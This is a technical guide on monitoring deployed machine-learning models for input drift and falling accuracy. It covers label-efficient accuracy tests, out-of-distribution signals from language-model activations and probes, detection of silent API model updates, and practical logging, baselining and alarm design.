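Smaller falls take many more labels to detect. A fall to 93% takes about 1,200, and a fall to 94% takes about 4,400. Showing that accuracy has fallen is easier than measuring the new accuracy precisely. With 220 labels and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus four percentage points.

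The staff could also use a martingale test, which lets them check the result after every label. They start with one unit of imaginary money, double it after each wrong prediction, and multiply it by 0.947 after each correct one. At an accuracy of 95%, the money neither grows nor shrinks on average. If they raise an alarm when it reaches 20 units, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If accuracy is 90% from the start, they need about 150 labels on average to detect it, and more if accuracy falls later.

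These numbers assume independent pictures, so the staff should pick them from many different uploads.

### Adding labels made by another model

When true labels are expensive, a second model can label the remaining inputs, but its mistakes would bias the estimate. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the true labels to remove that bias. The estimate for each batch is

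error rate = η × U + E − η × H

where E is the deployed network's true error rate on the labelled inputs. H is the share of those same inputs on which the second model's label differs from the network's, and U is that share among the unlabelled inputs. The weight η determines how much the unlabelled inputs count.

Suppose the shop has 100 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled pictures. The network is wrong on 9 of the labelled ones. The second model disagrees with it on 11% of the labelled pictures and 12% of the unlabelled ones. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 12 + 9 − 11 = 10%. The extra percentage point corrects for the labelled pictures probably being a little easier than the rest.

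The estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, because that model's mistakes affect U and H equally and cancel out. This requires the labelled and unlabelled inputs to come from the same distribution, and η to depend only on earlier batches. A poor second model makes the estimate noisier, and a lower η limits the added noise.

How much a good second model helps depends on how closely its disagreements with the network match the network's errors. Suppose the network errs on 10% of pictures, and the second model disagrees with it on 80% of those and on 5% of the rest. With plenty of unlabelled pictures and the best η, the variance of the accuracy estimate falls by almost half. At 20 true labels a day, the shop would need about 6 days instead of 11 to collect the equivalent of 220 labels.

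Zhang and colleagues mention that the deployed network could serve as the second model. This does not help if the monitor counts wrong labels, because the second model's labels would always match the network's. U and H would then both be zero, and the estimate would depend only on the true labels.

The method computes a lower limit for the error rate since monitoring began and an upper limit for the error rate before deployment. It raises an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance that the operator chooses. The operator also sets the maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm, and this maximum holds for any second model and any kind of drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) introduced the version that uses only true labels.

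The time to alarm is the average number of batches between a harmful change and the first alarm. Zhang and colleagues report earlier and more accurate detection than with existing supervised and unsupervised methods in image classification, language model monitoring and telecommunications. However, the method averages the error rate since monitoring began, so a fall in accuracy takes longer to detect if it happens late. If accuracy is 95% for 100 days and then falls to 90%, and the tolerance is two points, the average error rate passes 7% only on the 67th day after the fall. Even with unlimited labels, the monitor would not normally raise an alarm sooner. An operator can reduce this delay by restarting the monitor at fixed intervals and dividing the permitted false alarm probability among the restarts.

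The number of reference labels also matters. With 1,000 labels, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper limit on the true error rate 4.3 points above the measured rate, if the operator allows a 2.5% chance that the limit is too low. A network with a measured error rate of 5% could then have a true rate of 9.3%, which leaves little room to detect a rise to 10%. Zhang and colleagues use a tighter bound, but a small reference set still delays the alarm.

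### Why flagged inputs give the wrong accuracy

If a shop estimates accuracy only from the flagged pictures it already checks, the estimate can be too low. On the small clothing network's test set, it would be 65% instead of the true 80%, because the network mislabels flagged pictures more often than the rest.

The bias can occur without drift. When the pictures include no boots, the same network flags 158 of 9,000 and gets about 27 of those wrong. Its accuracy on the flagged pictures is therefore about 83%, while its true accuracy is 88.4%. A shop that compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that accuracy had fallen.

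Tracking the accuracy of flagged pictures over time does not solve this either. The small network leaves 96% of the boots unflagged, so most new errors never reach the reviewers. A better detector might leave fewer unflagged, but nobody can tell how many without labelling some of the unflagged pictures.

The correct estimate weights each group by its share of all pictures:

accuracy = (share flagged × accuracy of flagged) + (share unflagged × accuracy of unflagged)

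For the small network with 10% boots, this gives 0.02 × 65.5% + 0.98 × 79.8%, or 79.6%, with the flagged pictures making up only 2% of the weight. A shop can therefore use the labels from its review queue, as long as it also labels a random sample of the rest.

Sampling more heavily from the flagged pictures saves some labels, but not many. The invented detector flags 60% of boots and 5% of familiar garments. If it flags misclassified familiar garments no more often than others, then in the 10,000 pictures with 1,000 boots, the network misclassifies about 61% of the flagged pictures and 12% of the unflagged ones. Dividing the labels optimally between the two groups would reduce the number needed for a given precision by only about 17%, because most of the errors are in the much larger unflagged group.

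Labels that arrive on their own can cause the same bias. Customers are more likely to report a boot on the sneaker page than to confirm that a coat is labelled correctly, and a lender sees repayments only from applicants it accepted. The shop can correct this by labelling a random sample itself, but the lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally reject.

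## Using internal signals with large language models

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt, which may be a question, a document or a conversation. A vision-language model also handles images. Suppose the clothing shop adds a chat assistant built on such a model. The assistant has no list of ten labels, so the shop can't define an unfamiliar input as one whose class was missing from training.

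### What counts as unfamiliar

The training data is little help either. Developers often keep it secret. It is also so broad that the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has become blurry, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that needs no classes. An input x is unfamiliar if p(x) < ε, where p is the distribution regarded as normal and ε is a small threshold. The shop can take p to be the distribution of its own prompts from a period when the assistant worked well. A question in Portuguese is then unfamiliar if few customers wrote in Portuguese during that period, even though the model may have been trained on millions of Portuguese pages and may answer perfectly. A flag is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than it was for the boots, which the clothing network was certain to mislabel.

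Monitors score an embedding of the prompt instead of using the probability of its exact text, which falls with every additional word and would always make long prompts look strange. The score only has to rank prompts roughly by density.

Harmless changes are also more common in prompts than in product photographs. Customers ask about gifts in December, more of them write in Portuguese after an advertisement runs in Brazil, and some paste in entire emails. The shop can remove some of this variation by keeping a separate baseline for each language and range of prompt lengths.

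### From tokens to one score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. A 30-token prompt therefore yields 120,000 numbers in a layer of 4,000 units. Most current models use smoother activation functions than the ReLU, so few of these numbers are exactly zero, and counting rare co-activations would require an arbitrary cut-off for "active".

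The usual summary is the average embedding over all tokens. The shop can compare these averages between periods with the two-sample tests described earlier. *HoloAegis* (2026) uses a comparison that needs less computation, within a single conversation. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of the embeddings, scales both to length one, and raises an alert when 1 − s_fast · s_slow exceeds a threshold. The shop could use the same formula to compare this week's prompts with this year's.

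Averaging a text's token vectors can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0). Their method learns a direction w and gives more weight to tokens that point along it. If w is (1, 1), the familiar tokens have dot products with w of about 2 and −2, and their weighted average is close to 2. The unfamiliar tokens both have dot products of about 0, so their weighted average is also about 0. The method repeats this for many directions and adds up the squared differences from the reference texts.

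The team tested it on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. The detection rates below are for a false positive rate of 5%.

| Unfamiliar texts | Mahalanobis distance, averaged tokens | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 7.8% | 87.1% |
| Articles from other newsrooms | 36.0% | 94.2% |
| Reddit posts | 97.6% | 100% |
| Chat dialogues | 99.8% | 100% |

Averaging works well enough for detecting texts of a different type, but not news from another publisher. This also affects drift detection. If 10% of the articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail, the shop's sample-size formula gives a requirement of about 52,000 articles with the averaged signal and about 90 with the weighted one. However, the advantage nearly disappeared on English–French translation, where the weighted method still missed 70% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 77% for the best earlier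 method.

Output-based signals, which worked well for image classifiers, were weak here. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own output, had an average AUROC of 0.64 on the summarisation data and 0.42 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

Prompt length can also affect a distance computed from averaged token vectors. If tokens were independent, the squared distance from the overall mean would be about 100 times larger for an average of ten tokens than for an average of a thousand. Real tokens are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but a month with many short prompts could still raise the signal even if no new topics appeared.

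### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a change in its average is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Its encoder computes the features, and its decoder reconstructs the original activations from them. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that sets all but the k strongest features to zero before decoding. Because only a few features can be active, each ideally comes to represent one concept.

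To name a feature, Karmacharya and colleagues take the 25 training images that activate it most strongly and ask a vision-language model what the images have in common. For a chat assistant, the shop would use text passages instead of images.

The shop could then count how often each feature is active each month. *LatentDiff* (2026) does something similar for two collections of images. It compares the distribution of each feature's activations across the two collections and identifies the features overrepresented in one of them. The result is a list of concepts instead of a single distance.

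With 131,000 features on such a list, testing each at the 5% level would flag about 6,550 even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction prevents this and requires a tolerable number of extra prompts. If the shop knows the baseline exactly, it needs about 5,500 prompts to detect with 90% power that a feature has gone from 1% to 2% of prompts, compared with about 1,300 for a single planned test.

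Most evidence that sparse features detect unfamiliar inputs comes from images. Karmacharya and colleagues compare an input's features with the average for its predicted class, in several layers at once. Their method's average AUROC over eight collections was 0.924 with a transformer, the architecture that language models also use, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With a convolutional network, the figures were 0.896 and 0.893. A language model has no predicted class, so a monitor would need a different average, such as one for each cluster of reference prompts.

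Counts of features in text can also depend on wording. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how the same request in different words can activate a different combination of features. If the shop adds a button with suggested questions, the counts may change even though customers want the same things. The shop could reword some of its reference prompts and mark the features that change consistently as sensitive to wording.

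Features may not carry over well between languages. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, on eight datasets with altered prompts, including three in a different language. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features often did worse than plain logistic regression on the original activations. A feature that detects text about refunds in English therefore needs a separate check in Portuguese.

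### Following named units over time

In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) name parts of a network without training an autoencoder. CLIP is a vision-language model trained on captioned web images to place a picture and its caption close together in one embedding space. In the version they studied, the last layer of units feeds several attention heads, each combining information from different places in the picture. The picture's embedding is exactly the sum of one contribution from each unit-head pair.

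Each contribution lies in the same space as text, so a pair can be named by finding the words whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. A preliminary test showed that each pair needs only one direction. Replacing every pair's contribution with its projection onto one direction left accuracy on ImageNet at 70.7%, while doing the same with whole units reduced it to 66.9%.

Bu and Gandelsman monitored drift in Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs, which they sorted by year. For each of the words "yellow" and "convertible", they chose the five pairs closest to the word and measured how much those pairs contributed relative to the whole embedding. They report average correlations with the true proportions of 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible".

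These figures come from a point-biserial correlation, which relates a yes-or-no variable to a number. They were probably calculated by correlating, within each year, whether each picture shows a convertible with the strength of the "convertible" contribution, and then averaging over the years. If so, they don't measure how well yearly averages follow yearly proportions, and the evidence for tracking over time is a plot in which the two curves follow similar trends.

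On that reading, the named signal is also quite informative about single pictures. If a fifth of the cars are convertibles and the contributions are bell-shaped with equal spread, a correlation of 0.71 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96. However, detecting a convertible is a much narrower task than detecting anything unfamiliar.

A named signal also makes it easier to estimate the share of convertibles from the signal's average, because the operator can measure its average for convertibles in advance on any labelled set of car pictures. The name also helps the operator judge whether a change is harmful. The shop can ignore a rise in "handbag" during a sale and investigate a rise in "boot", whereas a count of anomalies would go up in both cases or perhaps in neither. But the shop would still need an unnamed anomaly signal for products that none of its names describe.

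The study covers two concepts, one dataset and the last layer of one type of CLIP, and it does not test alarms. The names given to the pairs also need checking. The pictures that one pair responded to most strongly showed people, but the word that best described the pair was "cnn". Some pairs still respond to several concepts, so a rise in a pair's contribution may come from a concept other than the one it is named for.

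### Descriptions in place of activations

A company may not be allowed to keep its users' prompts, and keeping embeddings instead can still reveal a good deal about the text. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a system that Microsoft uses in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users. ProxyDrift replaces each query with values on 21 dimensions. A language model inside the protected environment assigns the values for 17 dimensions, such as the user's intent, subject area, formality and urgency. The system measures the other four directly, including the query's language and length. Only these values leave the protected environment, and a daily job counts them.

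ProxyDrift compares the descriptors of current traffic with those of a test set that the company uses to evaluate its assistant. For each dimension, it computes the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common. It then shuffles the test set's shares among the values many times and computes the average distance d₀. The alignment score is

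a = max(0, 1 − d / d₀)

Suppose users request 60% Word files, 30% PowerPoint files and 10% PDFs, and the test set has 50%, 30% and 20%. The distance is 0.125, the average distance over all six orderings of the test set's shares is 0.296, and the score is 1 − 0.125/0.296 = 0.58. The overall score is a weighted average over the dimensions. Experts set the weights, and the system reduces the weight of any dimension that largely repeats another. For instance, three measures of query length would not count three times.

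For the task of creating Excel files, the company's old hand-made test set scored 0.284 against a week of traffic from April 2026, and a synthetic set of about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.917. The synthetic set was likely to score well because the team built it from the same traffic statistics that the score compares it with. The difference in the assistant's accuracy is more informative. On a five-point scale, its accuracy was 4.29 on the old test set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the old set had probably overstated how well it worked for real users.

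The shop could use the same score to compare two months of traffic, but it would need to know how much the score varies between normal months. It would also need to call a language model for every query. The shop would learn only about the dimensions it had chosen. For example, if many customers suddenly asked about one recalled jacket, the intent might still be "troubleshooting" and the subject "lifestyle". Updating the classifying model could also change the descriptors even if the queries stayed the same.

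The descriptors are weak predictors of user satisfaction. Levit and colleagues tested how well each dimension predicted a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 5,293 interactions. Only seven dimensions had a stable signal, and the best one removed about 2.5% of the uncertainty about the rating. A change in the descriptors is therefore a reason to evaluate the answers, but it doesn't measure their quality.

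### Detectors on shifted prompts

Many operators already run probes that estimate, for example, whether an answer is wrong or a conversation is harmful. They could also track a probe's average output as a drift signal, but drift can make the probe less accurate.

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers are. They measured how well each probe ranked the answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The table shows results for one of the most robust probes they tested, a simple probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

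| Data used to train the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no training to use, scored 0.57 on short answers. It did worse than the probe on familiar data but better on every kind of shifted data. On long answers it scored −0.01, so an operator would have had no working signal after a shift. The probes' failure on long answers came partly from how the team scored the training answers. When a language model judged those answers instead, the probes did better on shifted data, though still poorly.

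New probes trained on the shifted data worked well, so the activations still contain the information the probes need, but the relation between activations and correct answers changes from one dataset to another.

How much worse a probe performs on unfamiliar data depends on what it detects. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on others. On real conversations, the AUROC was 0.87 for recognising high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for replies that follow the user's instructions. Probes trained on the test distribution reached about 0.98 for all three. Improving a probe may take little new data, since 9 to 17 real examples of a new kind of conversation were typically enough for half of the possible improvement on that kind.

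*Legible Failures* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Its probe detects when a model mixes up which facts in a prompt belong together. When the prompts had new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interfering items, the probe outperformed the model's own confidence in all six models tested, by 0.10 on average. With two of these changes at once, it outperformed confidence in five of the six. These prompts all posed the same task, whereas Stacey and colleagues changed the dataset or the task, which probably explains most of the disagreement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes also perform poorly on long prompts and conversations with many turns.

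If a team's "harmful" probe fires on 5% of conversations instead of 3%, the team can't tell from that increase alone whether harmful conversations have become more common or the probe is misclassifying new ones. It has to label some of the conversations to find out.

### Has the traffic changed, or the model?

A shop that trains its own clothing network knows when the network changes, but it may not know when a provider changes a language model it rents over the internet. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, lists a provider's silent update and drift in the inputs as separate causes of failure, although both can appear as a gradual change in the answers. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites earlier work, which found that ChatGPT's accuracy and style changed while its version name stayed the same.

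The shop separates the two causes by sending the same test prompts every day, so customers cannot affect the answers, and comparing the results with a signal from live traffic.

| Live traffic signal | Fixed prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | The inputs have changed |
| Same | Changed | The model has changed |
| Changed | Changed | The model has changed, and the inputs may have too |
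| Same | Same | Neither check detects a change |

The third row is ambiguous if the live signal comes from the rented model. The shop can avoid this by computing prompt embeddings with a separate model that it stores and never updates, so the signal can change only when the inputs do.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the answers to a fixed prompt vary even without an update. *You've Changed* (2025) therefore collects many answers from each of two periods, measures their linguistic features, and compares the periods with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This method works with any model that returns text.

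Log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, are far more sensitive to small changes than counts of tokens in sampled answers. If an update lowers the probability of one token from 90% to 89.4%, the token's log probability falls by 0.0067. If technical noise has a standard deviation of 0.002, ten requests before the update and ten after it show a difference of more than seven standard errors. Detecting the same change with 90% power by counting how often the token appears in sampled answers would take about 22,000 requests.

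*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested this approach on a range of small changes and detected a single step of further training. One-token prompts worked almost as well as longer ones. However, only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for language models, returned log probabilities.

Like a drift test on a very large sample, such a sensitive test may trigger an alarm when new hardware or a slightly compressed model has not made any answer worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also lists edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, among the changes a user may want to detect. The shop should therefore include realistic questions with known answers among its fixed prompts, to check whether quality has fallen. These questions should cover every kind of request the shop cares about, because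 questions about shoes would not reveal a new filter for medical questions.

As Xie points out, a change can also come from the documents the assistant retrieves or from its tools. The shop can send each test prompt both directly to the model and through the complete assistant. If only the assistant's answers change, the cause is outside the model.

An operator with access to the activations can use the same prompts to check the monitor. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) describes the assumption behind any classifier built on embeddings, which is that an update barely changes the embedding of a given text. If an update rotated the embedding space, the distances between new prompts would stay the same, but the stored averages would be in the wrong place, so familiar prompts would look unusual.

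*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes mostly kept working after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, but often failed after fine-tuning (further training on new data). The information usually remained in the activations, but in a different direction from the one the probe read. Realigning the activations sometimes repaired the probe without new labels. For a drift monitor, the more direct repair is to run the reference prompts through the updated model and recompute the averages, which is possible only if the operator has kept those prompts.

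## Running the monitor in production

An operator who has chosen a signal, an alarm rule and a way to check accuracy still has to keep them working for months while the model, the customers and the equipment change.

### The reference set

The reference set should contain familiar inputs that the network did not train on, because a baseline built from training pictures is too narrow and makes ordinary traffic look like drift.

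Banf and Steinhagen (2022) provide evidence of this in *Supervising The Supervisor*, using pictures of steel surfaces. They trained networks to tell two kinds of surface apart and treated one kind as defect-free. Their monitor scored the embeddings with an isolation forest, which measures how few random splits are needed to separate an input from the training data. In all five experiments on one collection, new pictures of the "defect-free" surface received clearly different scores from training pictures of the same surface. The p-values correspond to gaps of roughly 30 to 45 percentage points between the two score distributions. On a second collection the gaps were smaller, and two of the five were not significant.

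The classifiers labelled between 31% and 82% of the unseen defects as defect-free, and the monitor caught 49% to 100% of these mistakes. However, Banf and Steinhagen set the threshold on training images and report no false positive rate. Given the gaps on the first collection, the monitor might also flag many sound pieces of steel in a factory.

Held-out pictures from the live system make the best reference. The shop can collect them by running the classifier and the monitor for several full weeks before anyone acts on their output. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), which describes software used at six hospitals, cites guidance that recommends such a silent period before clinicians use a model.

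The live pictures may already include boots, so staff should check a random sample of them. If they find none among 500, boots probably make up less than 0.6% of the total. The shop then uses one part of the reference set to choose its threshold and the other to measure the false positive rate.

### Testing with known unfamiliar inputs

Next, the shop creates drift deliberately to test the complete monitor, from incoming picture to notification. It can't assume that a purchased tool has passed such a test. A review by Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine report an evaluation in live production. Some vendors publish usage figures instead. One claims more than 4,000 teams as users and another claims more than 10 billion monitored predictions, but neither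 figure shows whether the monitors found anything.

For the test, the shop replays recorded normal days and replaces 1%, 5% or 10% of the pictures with ones from a class the network never saw. It counts the days until the alarm and repeats this a few hundred times with different days and pictures. It also replays days without replacements to measure false alarms.

The table shows roughly what the shop should expect at 1,000 pictures a day. The figures are based on a CUSUM chart with an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm limit of five standard deviations, and on the assumption that daily flag counts are normally distributed.

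| Share of boots | Average days to alarm, invented detector | Average days to alarm, small network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 930 | 930 |
| 1% | 15 | 580 |
| 5% | 2 | 110 |
| 10% | 1 | 27 |

With the small network, a 1% share of boots brings the average alarm forward only from day 930 to day 580, so an alarm would be only weak evidence of boots. The shop should record the smallest share that its monitor can detect in an acceptable time. For the hypothetical detector and a limit of three days, that share would be between 1% and 5%.

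The shop should run this test with more than one class, because boots and shirts had very different effects on the same kind of signal. It should replace whole uploads as well as scattered single pictures, because suppliers send similar pictures together. It can also add extra bags to see whether a harmless sale triggers the alarm, and blank, dark or wrongly coloured pictures to see what equipment faults look like. The shop can repeat these tests on recorded data after every update, which keeps the test pictures away from customers.

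### What to log

At launch, the shop starts logging one short record per picture. Each record should include the score and not just the flag, so that the shop can try a different threshold on past data. The record also needs the time, the source of the picture, the assigned label and the versions of the model and the monitor.

Such a record takes about 40 bytes: 16 for an identifier, 8 for the time, 4 each for the score and the confidence, and 2 each for the label, the source and the two versions. At one million inputs a day, that is 40 megabytes a day, or about 15 gigabytes a year. Storing all 10,762 activations of the clothing network at four bytes each would take 43 kilobytes per picture, which is 43 gigabytes a day and almost 16 terabytes a year, about a thousand times as much. Storing only the 128 activations of the last hidden layer would take half a gigabyte a day.

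The difference is larger for language models. If a model receives a million 30-token prompts a day, storing the activations of a single 4,000-unit layer for every token takes 240 gigabytes a day, even at two bytes per number.

The shop can't test a new signal on old traffic if it has kept only the scores, so it makes sense to also keep full activations for a small random sample. At a million pictures a day, the activations for a 1% sample take up 430 megabytes a day. If the shop also keeps the activations of flagged pictures, it should store them separately, because mixing them in would make the sample look more unusual than the traffic it represents.

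Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a similar division for hospitals. Their format, MedLog, has nine fields, including the model version, the person or program that called the model, the output and, where known, the patient's outcome. For an image, the record can hold an identifier that staff can use to retrieve it later. Internal values are optional, and a hospital can record them for a random sample or after a major update. The software opens the record when the model starts, so failed predictions are also logged.

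### Model updates

A new model version can shift the signal more than new content does. Replacing the nine-output boots network with its ten-output counterpart would raise the average count of rare co-activations on familiar pictures by 48%, more than twice the effect of having boots make up 10% of the inputs.

Retraining can also change what every unit responds to. Unit 17, for example, may respond to sleeves before retraining and to collars afterwards. The stored means, ranges and pair rates would then no longer describe the network.

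Quantization can hide drift by setting weak activations to zero. If it rounds activations to multiples of 0.03, any output below 0.015 becomes zero. About 1% of the positive activations in the clothing network are that weak, so a picture would lose about 1% of its active units and therefore about 2% of its active pairs. If rare pairs disappear at the same rate, their count falls by 2%, which more than offsets the 1.3% rise from a 10% share of shirts.

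A change in preprocessing, such as a new image resizing method or colour channel order, alters activations even though the network is the same. These changes typically appear as a sudden step in every source at once, at the time of a release.

After each such change, the shop has to run its stored reference pictures through the complete new system and recompute the summary, the threshold and the baseline. If the developers added those pictures to the new training data, the shop needs different held-out pictures. Last week's traffic is a poor substitute because it may already contain drift.

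Running the old and new versions side by side on the same traffic for a week helps. The shop can also send ten fixed pictures through the whole system every day, like the fixed prompts for the chat assistant. A classifier should give them the same scores each time, apart from rounding differences.

Many teams have the necessary records but do not use them this way. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. One participant said their team tracks configuration versions but does not automatically match them with changes in the monitored values. Marking every release on the drift chart would be an easy first step.

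### Seasons and weekdays

Suppose the shop's flag rate is normally 4% on Mondays, when it photographs shoes, and 6% on Thursdays, when it photographs coats. With a common baseline of 5%, the normal Thursday rate is one percentage point too high, or about 1.5 standard deviations at 1,000 pictures a day. A separate baseline for each weekday removes this offset, but eight weeks of data contain only eight Thursdays, so these baselines are less certain than a common one.

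Sales and holidays do not follow a weekly pattern, so the shop needs a calendar of them to interpret its chart. The teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed mostly relied on analysts to remember such events. MedLog records from a New York hospital system showed that a model predicting whether patients would attend appointments did worse during severe weather. Hospital logs would not include the weather unless someone added it.

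Regular patterns in flags can also follow the stages of a process. At a hospital in Bern, a model called BEACON warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Noori and colleagues examined its alarms for 212 admissions and found that 16.5% came in the first hour after admission. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later deteriorated and for those who remained stable. The hospital stopped sending these early alarms to physicians, who are usually at the bedside then. BEACON monitors patients rather than drift, but operators can correct a predictable burst of flags from a drift monitor in the same way, once they have confirmed from the log that the burst carries no information.

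### Broken cameras and missing data

A broken camera produces pictures unlike anything in the training data, so an internal signal may rise as it would for a new product. Ferreira and colleagues list defective pixels, shifted pixels and noise among the faults that can affect a sensor. Such a fault usually starts suddenly, affects one camera, and causes the same defect in pictures of every class of garment. Pictures of new products are sharp and often come from several cameras.

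Faults in the supply of data were the dominant type of failure in six of the seven focus groups. One team joined and filtered its data incorrectly and took a few months to notice that a filter had removed a quarter of it. An internal signal might never reveal this, because it scores only the inputs that arrive. Another team discovered an empty input field because the number of its model's predictions had dropped. The shop should therefore also count pictures per source and per hour.

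An alarm should respond to falls in the signal as well as rises, because some faults lower it. BEACON's predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory results became older, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A Mahalanobis distance can also give black images low scores.

Bajaj classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual review. The incidents come from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings, which rarely include failures that a monitor caught early, so silent failures probably make up a smaller share of all failures.

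### Small segments

A segment is a part of the traffic that shares a trait, such as the same supplier, camera or country. If a segment with 1% of the traffic becomes half unfamiliar, the overall unfamiliar share rises by only 0.5 percentage points. For the invented detector, the overall flag rate rises from 5% to 5.3%, while the segment's own rate rises from 5% to 32.5%.

The table shows how many pictures the shop needs to detect this with 90% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm per round of tests.

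| Test | Pictures tested | Pictures arriving in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic together | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Only the affected segment | 15 | 1,500 |
| Each of 100 segments, with Bonferroni correction | 35 per segment | 3,500 |

The shop does not know in advance which segment will change, so the last row is the realistic case. Detection is still about 16 times as fast there as with the test on all traffic. Without the correction, 100 daily tests at the 5% level would produce five false alarms a day on average.

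Testing segments separately helps less if boots arrive evenly from all suppliers, because each segment then shows the same small rise as the whole but has far fewer pictures to detect it with. The shop should keep both the overall test and the segment tests, and split the permitted false alarms between them.

Some common drift measures are unreliable for very small segments. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that the population stability index (PSI) often raised false alarms in batches of fewer than about 200 inputs. PSI sorts values into bins and sums (a − b) × ln(a/b) over them, where a is a bin's share of recent values and b is its share of reference values. Even without drift, these shares differ by chance, which makes the sum positive. With ten bins, a large reference set and the common threshold of 0.1, the false alarm rate is about 35%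 for batches of 100 inputs and about 2% for batches of 200. A monitor with a fixed PSI threshold would therefore raise most of its alarms in the smallest segments. The shop can merge these segments or collect their pictures over several days.

Comparing segments also helps find the cause of a shift. One team in a focus group reported that its model's outputs had shifted for every customer group, though in different ways. This suggested an internal fault, and the cause was an outage in a system that fed the model. A change in only one country might instead point to a local holiday.

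Hospitals have similar reasons to monitor sites separately, since each site has its own scanners and patients. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) gives each site its own monitor and combines their results into a common assessment. The paper tests this approach in a simulation with real imaging data, so the results do not show how many alarms a working hospital would receive.

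### Delay, computing, privacy and access

When a change is large, most of the damage can happen after the alarm. Suppose boots start making up 10% of a shop's 1,000 daily pictures, the alarm goes off after one day, and the shop takes five more days to fix the problem. Of the 600 boots that arrive in those six days, 500 arrive after the alarm, so a faster response could prevent much more of the damage than a faster test.

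Five days is not unusual. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners about problems with deployed models. About 40% said that finding and fixing a problem takes three days or more, 44% said one to two days, and 16% said less than a day. The practitioners estimated these times from memory, and their answers cover all kinds of problems, including slow responses and overloaded servers.

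The amount of computation depends on the signal, but a drift monitor can score just a sample of the inputs, and can do so after the predictions go out. With a million inputs a day, a random tenth gives 100,000 scores, more than the 55,000 needed to detect the half-point rise described above. A system that rejects individual inputs, however, has to score each one before it answers.

Stored embeddings can reveal private content, so the shop should decide how long it needs them. It might keep scores for two years, embeddings for a month, and pictures only while they wait for review. Using a nearest-neighbour distance requires keeping the embeddings of all training inputs, including those of people who later ask the shop to delete their data. The shop could avoid storing embeddings by computing each score immediately and discarding the activations, but then it could not recompute old scores with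 a new monitor.

A vendor's interface often returns labels but no activations. The shop can monitor the labels or compute embeddings with its own network. Those embeddings show whether the pictures have changed, but not which pictures produce unusual activations in the vendor's network. If the shop's network was trained on many kinds of footwear, it might place boots among its ordinary inputs even though the vendor's training data had none. The contract should at least require the vendor to return a version number and announce updates.

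### Responding to an alarm

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) gives three possible causes that an engineer cannot tell apart from the statistical alert alone: a harmless temporary change, a real shift in the market, and an error in the company's own data. It makes sense to start with checks that take minutes and leave labelling for later.

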